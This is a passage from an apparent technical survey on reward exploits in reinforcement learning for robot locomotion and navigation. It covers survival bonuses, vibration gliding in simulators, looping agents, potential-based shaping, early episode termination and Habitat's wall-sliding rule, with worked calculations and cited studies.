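When Bora moved the humanoid to rough terrain, the reward lost its waist penalty because Bora had taken the list of terms from a robot that turns by rotating its hips, which had no such penalty. The waist then turned to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. In the training log, this policy still had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% compared with 5.3%).

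A joint that appears in no reward term still affects the return indirectly, perhaps because the robot balances slightly better with its body twisted. If this effect keeps increasing with the joint's angle, even slightly, across the whole range, the best angle is at the joint's upper limit.

The usual fix is to add a penalty μ(q − q₀)² for moving the joint away from its middle position q₀. If g rises at a constant rate g′, the best angle is then g′/(2μ) from the middle, or at the limit if that is closer. Suppose g rises by 0.1 per radian. Bora's waist can turn 0.785 radians from the middle, so any μ above 0.064 moves the best angle off the limit. But that angle is still 29° from the middle when μ = 0.1, and about 3° when μ = 1. A designer who checks only whether the joint touches its limit could miss that the robot still walks with its waist twisted.

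Many reward functions include a single penalty for moving any joint away from a default posture. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, and *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) both have one. Bora eventually chose to command the waist instead. The policy receives a target angle of up to 0.7 radians (40°) to either side, which is zero half the time, and earns exp(−error²/0.2²) for matching it. The average waist error at the end of the four training stages was 0.057 to 0.067 radians (3 to 4°). This term is also a bell curve, but it is narrow, so the same indirect benefit moves the joint much less.

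Whether the twisted waist was a failure depends on what the robot has to do. If it only has to stay on its feet, a lower fall rate is an improvement, and the twist, though unexpected, might be acceptable. The twist becomes a failure once the robot has to face the way it walks or use its arms in front of it. The comparison of fall rates is also rough, because Bora's terrain gets harder as the policy improves, so the two policies may have been walking on terrain of different difficulty.

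Green and colleagues dealt with a similar gap in the reward for Cassie. They gave 70% of the reward for following a simplified model of walking, a point mass bouncing on two springy legs. The model's feet are points, so it doesn't specify how a real foot should tilt. They therefore gave another 20% for keeping the toes forward and the feet parallel to the ground.

### Rewards that a motionless robot can collect

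Locomotion rewards often include a fixed bonus for every time step on which the robot hasn't fallen, so a robot can collect the full bonus by standing still. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler et al., 2026) explains that the standard reward for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use to test learning algorithms, includes such a bonus, called the "healthy" reward.

Whether that makes standing the best policy depends on how often a walking robot falls. Let b be the bonus, w the extra reward per step for walking, and p the chance of falling on each step. Standing safely forever has a return of b/(1 − γ), and walking has a return of

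(b + w) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, an early policy that falls once every 50 steps needs w to be about 2 before walking has a higher expected return than standing. A better policy that falls once every 1,000 steps needs only 0.1. If the robot never falls, any positive w is enough. A survival bonus that doesn't stop a skilled policy from walking can therefore keep an early policy standing still, and the early policy may never walk enough to improve.

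Some survival bonuses are hard to recognize. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with a reward that included a score for how good its gait looked. Every 200,000 steps, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, rated a short clip from 0 to 10. The rating set a fixed amount that was added to the reward at every step until the next rating. A score of 6 added 0.05 per step, whatever the robot was doing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this gives a total discounted reward of 5 to a robot that never falls and less to one that falls early. As Fu and colleagues point out, such a term only changes the value of survival and cannot directly reward a particular posture or gait.

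Penalties can also teach a robot to fall on purpose, because falling ends the episode. If the total reward is −0.1 per step, for example, a robot that falls immediately avoids losing a total of 10 over the next 100 steps. *MuJoCo Playground* replaces negative total rewards with zero, so ending an episode early can never raise the return. However, a clumsy robot and a very clumsy one can then both receive zero, in which case training can't use the reward to favor the better one.

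Energy penalties can also favour standing still, as the previous section described. To counter this, designers can raise the penalty's weight steadily during training or adapt it to the policy's current performance, as *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) does.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear case of a motionless policy. A simulated quadruped has to place its feet on a sequence of targets, each 7.5 cm in radius. It trots, so at any time two diagonally opposite feet have new targets and the other two are on their old ones. The paper adds a "foot stay" reward to keep the robot from lifting a foot off a target as soon as the foot lands there. Before weighting, each of the two feet on old targets earns 1 per step at the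 edge of the target and 1.5 at the centre.

A robot that stopped moving could collect up to 3 per step this way indefinitely, while avoiding the penalties for slipping feet and jerky actions. Coholich and colleagues call this a degenerate policy and added another term to rule it out. The robot's legs follow a built-in stepping cycle whose frequency the policy can set. The new term gives a reward equal to that frequency whenever the cycle is in its swing phase, when the feet should be in the air.

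With a fixed bonus for being in the swing phase, the policy could stop the cycle halfway through a swing and collect the bonus without moving. Multiplying the bonus by the cycle's frequency prevents this, because a stopped cycle has a frequency of zero and earns nothing. However, the new term also gives more reward for faster stepping, regardless of where the feet land.

Coholich and colleagues had a high-level planner choose the footstep targets for which the critic predicted the highest return. On its own, this rule makes the robot step in place, probably because a target right under the foot is the easiest to hit. They had to add a term that favors targets farther along the direction of travel.

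### Spinning without rolling

Designers sometimes reward something that normally accompanies the movement they want. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a 25 cm robot modelled on TARS from the film *Interstellar*. The robot has four flat legs side by side that swing at the hip and change length. In the film, TARS walks and also rolls by spreading its legs like the spokes of a wheel. They worked out both gaits with equations and ran them on the physical robot, then used PPO in simulation to look for other gaits.

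In one experiment, a robot learned to walk on two legs using a reward for progress along the desired heading, a bonus for staying upright, and penalties for energy use, large actions and reaching the joint limits. To get it to roll, researchers added a reward for angular velocity, since a rolling robot has to rotate. When this term was dominant, the robot rocked in place to maximize its spin. When the heading term was dominant, it made frog-like hops and twisted towards the goal.

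With a leg radius of 0.124 m, the robot rotates at about 4.1 radians per second when it rolls at 0.51 m/s. A robot that rocks 30° to each side twice a second averages about 4.2 radians per second, so a term that counts rotation in both directions would reward both about equally. A term that subtracts backward rotation from forward rotation would give the rocking robot a total of zero over each cycle, but a robot could still earn the reward by spinning its legs without gripping the floor.

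It is less clear whether the rocking was a hack or a poor local optimum. Rolling would have earned as much for spin and more for progress, which suggests that it had the higher return and PPO failed to find it. But if the reward still included the upright bonus, rocking may have had the higher return, because a gently rocking robot would have kept most of the bonus, while a rolling robot would have lost much of it by being upside down half the time.

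Changing the reward alone never produced rolling. The robot learned to roll only after Sripada and Warrier locked its outer hips at 90°, which turned the legs into a wheel with fixed spokes and made most other movements impossible. The learned gait closely matched the one they had calculated. When they trained the robot directly on uneven ground, it always learned to walk instead.

Sripada and Warrier count the frog hop among the failures in the attempt to produce rolling, but later in the same paper they describe it as one of the novel gaits found through reinforcement learning.

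### Gliding on vibrating joints

The standard test problem for simulated humanoids is Humanoid-v5, which runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation describes its goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The policy's actions are torques that the simulator applies directly at seventeen joints. Because there is no motor in between, the torque can jump from one extreme to the other in consecutive actions.

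Policies often learn unwanted movements that the reward does not penalize. Fu and colleagues write that humanoids trained without a smoothness term consistently learn jerky, high-energy gaits. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) found similar gaits when the reward covered only forward speed. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) reports that four-legged robots can develop violent vibrations when the reward covers only the task.

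Vibration can move a body without any steps. If a foot presses hard on the floor as it sweeps backward and lightly as it returns, friction pushes the body slightly forward each cycle. At 25 cycles a second, four millimetres per cycle add up to 0.1 m/s, and the robot seems to glide. A vibrating phone can creep across a real table in the same way. But simulators simplify contact forces, and small errors in each cycle can add up to a speed that would be impossible on a real floor.

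The best-documented case involves an ant rather than a humanoid. Lupu and colleagues built a physical version of the simulated Ant, with a body 15 cm across and a mass of 1.2 kg. In their early experiments, the policy learned in simulation to jitter the robot's feet by switching between extreme commands, which slid the robot forward and earned a high reward. The same commands produced no forward motion on the physical robot, so the behavior was a simulator exploit. Lupu and colleagues mention these runs only briefly and give no speeds or rewards for them.

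They changed the simulator and kept the reward the same. They sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until the robot no longer slid. They also gave the simulated motors a time constant of 0.12 seconds. If this acts as a simple lag, it reduces a 25 Hz vibration to about 5% of its commanded amplitude, but a one-second leg swing only to about 80%.

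A vibrating gait rarely works on a real robot because of the limits of its motors. As *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) explains, an actuator can't follow commands that change faster than its bandwidth allows. Delay makes the problem worse. *Push the Limit* trains its sprinter with random motor delays of up to 20 milliseconds. At 25 vibrations a second, a 20-millisecond delay is half a cycle, so a forward push can arrive when the leg should be moving back.

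If a leg's inertia is the main load, the torque needed to swing it through a given angle rises with the square of the frequency. Swinging it 5° to each side 25 times a second takes about 156 times as much torque as doing it twice a second. *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (2019) describes a simulated person whose ankles moved at high frequency with unnaturally large torques because nobody had tuned the joints' springs and torque limits.

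The usual way to discourage vibration through the reward is to penalize the change from one action to the next. Green and colleagues devote 10% of Cassie's reward to this penalty and report that without it the policy can learn to oscillate the motor commands rapidly. In the ANYmal reward, the penalty is 0.01 times the squared change. Squaring makes the penalty very small for small vibrations, as it did for slow drift. If twelve joints flip between +1 and −1 at every step, the penalty is 0.48 per step, or about half the reward for perfect velocity tracking. If they flip between +0.1 and −0.1, it is only about 0.005.

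*BeamDojo* also penalizes changes in the action's rate of change, measured as aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂. This quantity is zero when an action rises steadily and large when it reverses direction, so the term penalizes vibration more than quick, deliberate movement.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model's rating of a gait could replace such penalties. Across four commercial models, jerkier clips wrongly received higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.66 between jerkiness and rating. They attribute this to the models having learned from human video to associate large limb movements with confidence.

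The paper's own method raises the penalties on fast-moving joints when progress stalls. In one long run, it produced 59.5% less joint acceleration than an earlier method, but over three new seeds the difference was 7.2% and not statistically significant. The smoother policy mainly moved a few joints and held the others almost still. Its episodes averaged only about 1.9 seconds, so these figures describe a robot that is just starting to walk.

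### Whether adding terms ever ends

Each fix to the reward removes one exploit but adds a weight to tune, and it can also create another exploit. Coholich and colleagues added a foot-stay reward to fix a problem with their reward for hitting targets. The foot-stay reward let a policy collect reward without moving, so they added a reward for the swing phase. According to Green and colleagues, researchers often write long and complex rewards to prevent policies from exploiting the reward or the simulator.

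Locomotion rewards now have many terms. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* uses at least fourteen, including penalties for sliding feet, for stumbling and for having both feet off the ground. Trying three values for each of nine weights means testing 19,683 combinations, and eighteen weights would require about 387 million. Nobody searches all of them, so designers adjust a few weights at a time and copy the rest from earlier robots, which is how Bora's humanoid lost the penalty on its waist.

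Penalty weights tuned in one setup don't always work in another. Fu and colleagues found that changing only the length of MuJoCo's time step altered the measured joint acceleration almost fivefold. A penalty that squares this acceleration can therefore change by a factor of up to 25 at the same weight. Their smoother gait did not transfer to another simulator or to the Unitree G1 humanoid, even after they rescaled the weight.

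Still, adding reward terms often works. *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) tested some of HumanoidBench's 27 simulated humanoid tasks using a planning method, which searches for good actions in the simulator instead of training a policy. The original rewards produced unrealistic behaviour even with planning, so reinforcement learning wasn't the cause. With added terms for posture and smooth control, the robot moved realistically and also reached the highest scores on the tasks tested.

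Because a robot has a fixed number of joints, a designer can permanently close some gaps in the reward by making sure that it includes every joint. The trade-offs between reward terms are harder to check, and new commands can expose new exploits. For example, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) includes a term for a failure that appeared only when the robot had to walk backwards at low speed.

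In other cases, no reward term can help. Bora tried to make a humanoid lift one leg by making seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each change improved the quantity it targeted, but the robot never stood on one leg because the example movement it was supposed to copy would have tipped it over.

Lupu and colleagues trained a physical ant robot with a single-term reward, the distance it moves in the target direction during each step. Standing still or rocking back and forth therefore earns no net reward. The robot learned on a real floor, so there was no simulator to exploit, and it could walk competently after about an hour. The task suited such a simple reward because the ant has oversized motors and can keep walking if it rolls onto its back. But the reward didn't account for wear, and the robot gradually wore holes in its feet, so Lupu and colleagues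 fitted it with plastic socks.

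## Exploits of navigation rewards

The physical ant earned nothing by rocking back and forth because its reward counted backward movement as negative progress. Some of the earliest known exploits in navigation came from rewards that did not penalize backward movement.

### Driving in loops

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It was rewarded on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the other half. Circling also helped the agent stay upright, because a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

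If the reward is proportional to the distance gained toward the goal, a bicycle circling with a radius of 30 metres earns reward for 60 metres of progress on each 188-metre lap. Riding straight at the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but the reward stops when the bicycle arrives.

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a similar loop in a small physical robot that ran a learning algorithm on board. The robot had to stay on a marked path and could go forward, left or right. It learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of these actions, so it could drive over the first straight stretch again and again instead of following the bends. A reward based purely on position was impractical because the robot had few sensors. The fix was an extra reward for the forward action, which the robot did not receive while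 zigzagging backwards.

A short calculation shows how much a loop can be worth. Suppose a robot moves one metre per step, earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If moving away is free, a robot that steps back and forth forever earns

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.

If every metre of retreat costs 1, it earns

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.5.

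A bonus for arriving could also make looping less rewarding than finishing, but it would have to be very large. If retreat is not penalized, a robot one metre from the goal earns more by pacing in front of it than by finishing, unless the bonus exceeds the reward for about 49 metres of progress. Wang and colleagues' reward for crossing city streets has an arrival bonus equal to the reward for ten metres of progress, but it is safe from loops because it penalizes retreat.

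### Potential-based shaping

Adding auxiliary terms to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known shaping bugs come from terms that lack a particular mathematical form. To build a term with that form, the designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For navigation, a natural choice is minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

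F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, adding F to any reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever Φ the designer picks. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

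The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the extra rewards over T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The returns of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, which preserves their whole ranking, including the best policy. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, exact shaping can't create or remove a hackable pair of rewards.

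The table gives the total shaping reward for three behaviours of a robot that starts 20 metres from its goal and moves one metre per step, again with γ = 0.99. The totals exclude any bonus for reaching the goal.

| Behaviour | Progress rewarded, retreat free | Progress rewarded, retreat charged | Exact potential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Steps back and forth forever | 50.3 | 0.5 | 20 |
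| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The exact form gives every behaviour the same total, so the rest of the reward determines which behaviour is best. If the rest is only a bonus for reaching the goal, driving there is best.

The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The discount factor in F must be the same as the one in the return.
- Φ must depend only on the state, and it must stay bounded, or the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) may not vanish.
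- If an episode can end, the potential has to be zero at the end. Otherwise the leftover differs between a robot that stops near the goal and one that stops far away.
- The original proof assumes a finite number of states, as Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out in lecture slides on the theorem. The sum above doesn't need this assumption.

Under the third condition, a robot that crashes ten metres from the goal must receive a final shaping reward of 10, because its potential jumps from −10 to 0. Few designers would choose this rule deliberately, because it gives the crash the same total shaping reward as an arrival and relies on the collision penalty to distinguish them.

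The theorem also concerns only the returns of policies. It doesn't guarantee that PPO will find the best one.

### What the usual progress reward does instead

Most navigation rewards use the plain difference d − d′, where d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it. With Φ = −d, the exact form would be d − γd′. The two are related by

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′.

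The usual reward is therefore exact shaping plus a penalty of (1 − γ)d′ at every step, which acts like a time penalty that shrinks as the robot approaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.15 per step at 15 metres from the goal and 0.01 at one metre. Because of this penalty, standing still earns 0 under the usual reward in the table and 20 under exact shaping.

The hidden penalty usually encourages useful behavior, but it can also affect the route. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, agents trained in Habitat, a simulator that contains scans of real buildings. They earned the usual progress reward, measured along the shortest walkable route, plus 2.5 for success, and lost 0.01 per step. In a second version, the progress term faded to zero over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. For one agent that could turn while driving, this raised the success rate from 93.2%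 to 98.8% and the speed score, which compares the time taken with the fastest possible time, from 82.2 to 88.9 out of 100. Results hardly changed for an agent that had to stop to turn.

The paper attributes the improvement to the progress term, which it says encourages the shortest path even when a longer curve would be faster. This explanation is incomplete, because every route to the goal earns the same total progress unless rewards are discounted, so the term can change which route is best only through discounting. If γ is 0.99, discounting creates an implicit penalty of 0.1 per step at ten metres from the goal, ten times the explicit time penalty. This gives the agent a strong incentive to close the distance early, even if a wider curve would reach the goal sooner. The term may also have influenced which routes the agent tried during training.

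Designers have a practical reason to avoid the exact form: it can give a positive reward for moving the wrong way. A robot 15 metres from the goal that backs up by 10 centimetres earns 15 − 0.99 × 15.1 = 0.05. Standing still would have earned 0.15 and advancing 0.25, so the actions are still ranked correctly, and later rewards offset the surplus. But PPO relies on the critic to predict those later rewards, and early in training the critic predicts them badly.

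### A test on a running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid. The policy controlled ten leg joints, and the robot could run at about 3.5 m/s. The basic reward encouraged tracking the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized effort, abrupt actions and falling.

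Jeon and colleagues compared this basic reward with two versions that added scores for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. The robot earned these scores at every step in the direct version, but only the change in each score from one step to the next in the potential version. They ran each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots and 1,000 rounds of PPO per run.

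All three versions ended with similar performance. The potential version learned only slightly faster, but its final basic reward varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. It was also much less sensitive to its weights. It changed little when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, whereas large weights in the direct version made the robot give up speed tracking for posture. The direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

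Average body height shows the same difference. Robots trained with direct reward terms averaged 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those trained with potential-based terms averaged 0.639 metres. The designers had guessed the target height, and the potential-based terms let the policy depart from it.

These results agree with the theory but don't test it exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals exact shaping plus a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), by the same algebra as before. At their discount factor of 0.99, the robot earned 1% of each posture score directly. Under exact shaping, a robot that held a perfect posture with a score of 1 would have lost 0.01 at every step.

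With the basic reward alone, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this posture gave the robots more sideways stability early in training and then persisted. Adding the potential-based terms straightened the legs. Exact potential-based shaping can't change which gait is best, so the inward legs were probably a poor local optimum that the extra terms helped PPO avoid. The remaining 1% of direct reward may also have contributed.

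Exact shaping changes the expected return from a state by the same amount for every action, which leaves the advantages unchanged, so it can help only while the critic is still wrong. The gain in speed was small because Jeon and colleagues' basic reward already gave the critic something to learn from at every step. A robot rewarded only for reaching its goal has more to gain from shaping. In a later comparison of ways to combine a task reward with auxiliary terms, described in the next section, potential-based shaping performed poorly.

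### Ending the episode early

A penalty for every step discourages loops and idling, but it also makes it worthwhile to end the episode. Suppose each step costs 0.1, the goal is worth 10 and lies 200 steps away, and a collision costs 5 and ends the episode. There is no progress term, and γ = 0.99. Driving to the goal has a return of about

−0.1 × (1 − γ²⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) + 10γ²⁰⁰ = −8.7 + 1.3 ≈ −7.3.

Crashing immediately has a return of −5, so the best policy is to hit the nearest obstacle. Standing still forever has the lowest return, −10. The same incentive can lead a walking robot to learn to fall on purpose.

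With these numbers, driving to the goal earns a higher return than crashing if the goal is less than about 138 steps away. A policy could therefore look competent in tests with nearby goals but crash immediately when the goal is far away.

A collision penalty larger than c/(1 − γ) rules the problem out, where c is the penalty per step and γ is the discount factor. A robot that never reaches the goal loses at most this much in discounted step penalties, so standing still is better than crashing, whatever the distance to the goal. In the example, the collision penalty would have to exceed 10. The reward of Wang and colleagues meets this condition if its discount factor is 0.99, since its step penalty of 0.01 adds up to at most 1 and its collision penalty is 5.

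Exact potential-based shaping can't fix the example because it preserves the ranking of policies, and crashing ranks first. The usual progress reward removes the exploit because it departs from the exact form. If the robot covers 20 metres in 200 steps and earns 1 per metre, the progress reward cancels the cost of each step, and the trip is worth about 1.3.

A robot may also be able to end the episode without crashing. The agents in *Success Weighted by Completion Time* signal arrival by setting their speed and turning rate to zero. This ends the episode, with no penalty if the signal is wrong. According to the paper, without the progress term, an agent early in training would be encouraged to stop immediately to avoid the penalty for further steps.

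With γ = 0.99 again, an agent that wanders until the 500-step limit gets a return of about −1, while one that reaches the goal after 60 steps gets about 0.9, including the bonus of 2.5 and the step penalties. Trying to reach the goal is therefore better than stopping at the start only if the agent succeeds in more than about 52% of its attempts. An untrained agent succeeds far less often. The progress term rewards it just for getting closer, and by the time the term has faded, the agent has already learned that reaching the goal is worthwhile.

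Another solution is to omit the time penalty. Qian and colleagues give their robot a reward of 2 for every metre of progress and 10 for reaching the goal, and subtract a penalty for collisions. Doing nothing earns zero, so the robot has no reason to crash. Discounting still favours reaching the goal quickly, since the goal bonus is worth 9.0 if the robot arrives after ten steps and 1.3 if it takes 200.

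This gives a robot less incentive to free itself when it gets stuck. On 100 simulated obstacle courses, Qian and colleagues' policy ran out of time in 9.3% of trials when it had to find its own way, but in 1.4% when it had a planned route to follow. This suggests that the robot had mostly been losing its way, so the reward is probably not the main cause of the timeouts.

### Sliding along walls

The best-measured exploit in navigation comes from a collision rule in Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation competition in 2019. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether a policy that beats another in Habitat also beats it on a real robot.

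In Habitat's standard settings at the time, a simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping. Many video games use the same rule to make steering easier for players. Policies trained with reinforcement learning used the sliding to get around obstacles without steering past them. The real robot, LoCoBot, is a small wheeled machine with bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

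#### How the test worked

Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, so every real trip had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. To succeed, the robot had to signal its arrival within 20 centimetres of the goal, after no more than 200 steps and 40 collisions.

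They tested nine policies, each trained for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings. The policies differed in their visual input (colour images, depth, or depth estimated from colour), in how much random error their movements had during training, and in whether they had trained with sliding. Each policy made five trips in each layout, three times each, for a total of 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated runs.

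A correlation near 1 between the nine policies' scores in simulation and in reality would mean that simulation predicts which policies will do well. Under the competition's collision rule, the correlation was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL, which also accounts for path length. All but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, while their real success rates varied widely. Of the 36 pairs of policies, nine were ranked in the opposite order by SPL in simulation and in reality.

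Kadian and colleagues then searched for better simulator settings, switching sliding on and off and trying eleven levels of movement error. The best combination, no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success rate and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. The policies and real runs were the same in both comparisons, and the competition's settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

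With only nine policies, these correlations are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also chose the new settings and measured the improvement on the same data. Sliding clearly made simulated success a poor guide in this room, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

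#### Why sliding is a simulator exploit

Sliding is a simulator exploit because it pays off only under a contact rule that doesn't hold in the world.

A flaw in how Habitat measured path length made sliding along walls more advantageous. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between the robot's starting and ending positions. When the robot slid around a corner, that line could pass through the wall, and the recorded path could be shorter than the shortest route a robot could take. SPL can't exceed 1, but the missing distance could still offset a detour elsewhere on the trip. According to *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, the reward commonly used with Habitat multiplied the bonus for arriving by SPL. An agent whose measured path cut through walls could therefore also earn a larger bonus in training. The measurement would be wrong even if real robots slid along walls.

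#### How much the policies depended on it

Policies that exploit sliding did less badly in Kadian and colleagues' measurements than their phrase "fail disastrously in the real world" suggests. The table shows average SPL, calculated from the scores they report for each policy. The last two columns come from a larger set of simulated homes, offices and other furnished buildings.

| Policies | Real room | Simulated room, sliding on | Simulated room, sliding off | Other buildings, sliding on | Other buildings, sliding off |
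|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

In the real room, the policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than those trained without it, although the best policy, with an SPL of 0.74, was trained without it. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because only the policies trained without sliding were also trained with random movement errors. Both groups scored higher in simulation with sliding than in the real room, and the gap was larger for the policies trained with sliding.

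The dependence on sliding is clearest in the furnished buildings. Without sliding, the policies trained with it lost 44% of their SPL there, and the others lost 27%. A room with a few cardboard boxes probably has too few corners for the exploit to matter as much.

#### What changed afterwards

The organizers of the Habitat competition turned sliding off for the 2020 edition. *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, published in 2021, still used the 2019 settings, with sliding on, for its comparisons in simulation. But it trained the policies that would run on a physical LoCoBot without sliding, as Kadian and colleagues had advised. Two other simulators used in navigation research, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, also had sliding on by default when Kadian and colleagues wrote.

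### Guards in a 2026 reward

Newer rewards often include rules aimed at several of these exploits. *X-NavDP* (Yang, Zeng et al., 2026) trained one navigation policy for a wheeled robot, a quadruped and a humanoid. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then improved through reinforcement learning in simulated homes and shops. It proposed a short path every three seconds, and a separate controller followed it.

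| Rule in the reward | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|
| Progress counts only if the robot moves in the direction it is facing | Backing towards the goal |
| Too little progress in three seconds brings a penalty | Dawdling and short back-and-forth movements |
| Distance near obstacles counts as longer | Hugging walls |
| Moving less than 0.2 m in 6 seconds brings a penalty, and 12 seconds without moving ends the episode | Standing still |
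| Collisions bring a penalty but don't end the episode | Crashing to avoid later penalties |
| The robot must slow to below 0.25 m/s within 0.5 m of the goal, and arrival counts 4 seconds later | Racing through the goal |

The first rule addresses a problem seen earlier in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, where agents that could reverse did so excessively and made poor use of their forward-facing camera. The final versions of those agents could therefore only drive forwards. Yang and colleagues' robots can still reverse, which they sometimes need to do to get out of a dead end, but they earn no progress reward for it. Some designers avoid having to define progress by judging the goal only at the end of an episode, as a later section describes.

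The progress rule has an exception for turning. A robot in a dead end has to turn around and drive away from the goal, so the rule doesn't penalize a retreat if the robot turns by more than 60° within the three seconds. In principle, this reopens the loophole that the bicycle agent exploited, because a robot driving in tight circles would gain progress while approaching the goal and lose none while moving away.

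A separate penalty of 0.025 per simulator step keeps the robot from gaining reward by going in circles, as it otherwise could. If the wheeled robot takes ten steps a second, as its controller settings imply, the penalty totals 0.75 every three seconds. Progress adds at most 1.125 in the same time. A circling robot spends about half its time moving away, so it averages no more than about 0.56 from progress and loses reward overall.

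A robot can also exploit the collision penalty, though to a lesser degree. Each time it hits something within a metre of its previous collision, the penalty is 10% smaller than the last one. If it scrapes along a wall with constant force, the penalties therefore add up to no more than ten times the first, however long the wall is. The simulator's walls are solid, so the robot can't cut through them as in Habitat, but long contact brings a smaller total penalty than the same number of collisions spaced more than a metre apart.

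The 12-second limit ends the episode, which also stops the step penalty. A robot that can't find a way to the goal might lose less reward by standing still for 12 seconds than by searching until the normal limit of 122 seconds. This depends on how quickly the penalty for standing still accumulates, so the designers have to balance it against the step penalty, as they would balance a crash penalty against a time penalty.

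Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 61.2% to 84.3% in 40 simulated scenes the policy had not trained on, and from 10% to 65% in difficult real-world layouts. These gains are for the whole method, so they don't measure how much each guard contributed. Exploration mattered at least as much as the reward. In a smaller experiment with 24 training scenes, the success rate fell from 80.5% to 6.2% when Yang and colleagues removed the part of the method that made the robot try sideways, backward and roundabout paths.

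## Keeping auxiliary terms from displacing the task

A designer who adds auxiliary terms to a reward also has to decide how much they count. If J is the return from the task reward and H the return from the auxiliary terms, training usually maximizes

J + λH,

where the designer picks the weight λ by hand. If λ is too small, the auxiliary terms have no effect. If it is too large, the best policy ignores the task.

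Suppose a robot's task reward is its forward speed in metres per second, and its only auxiliary term is a penalty for energy use. The table uses invented energy figures to show the reward per step for three policies.

| Policy | Task reward | Auxiliary reward | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
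| Runs | 2 | −6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.6 |

Running is best when λ is below 0.25, walking is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and standing still is best above 0.5. The designer can't work out these thresholds beforehand because they depend on how much energy a good runner uses, and nobody has trained one yet.

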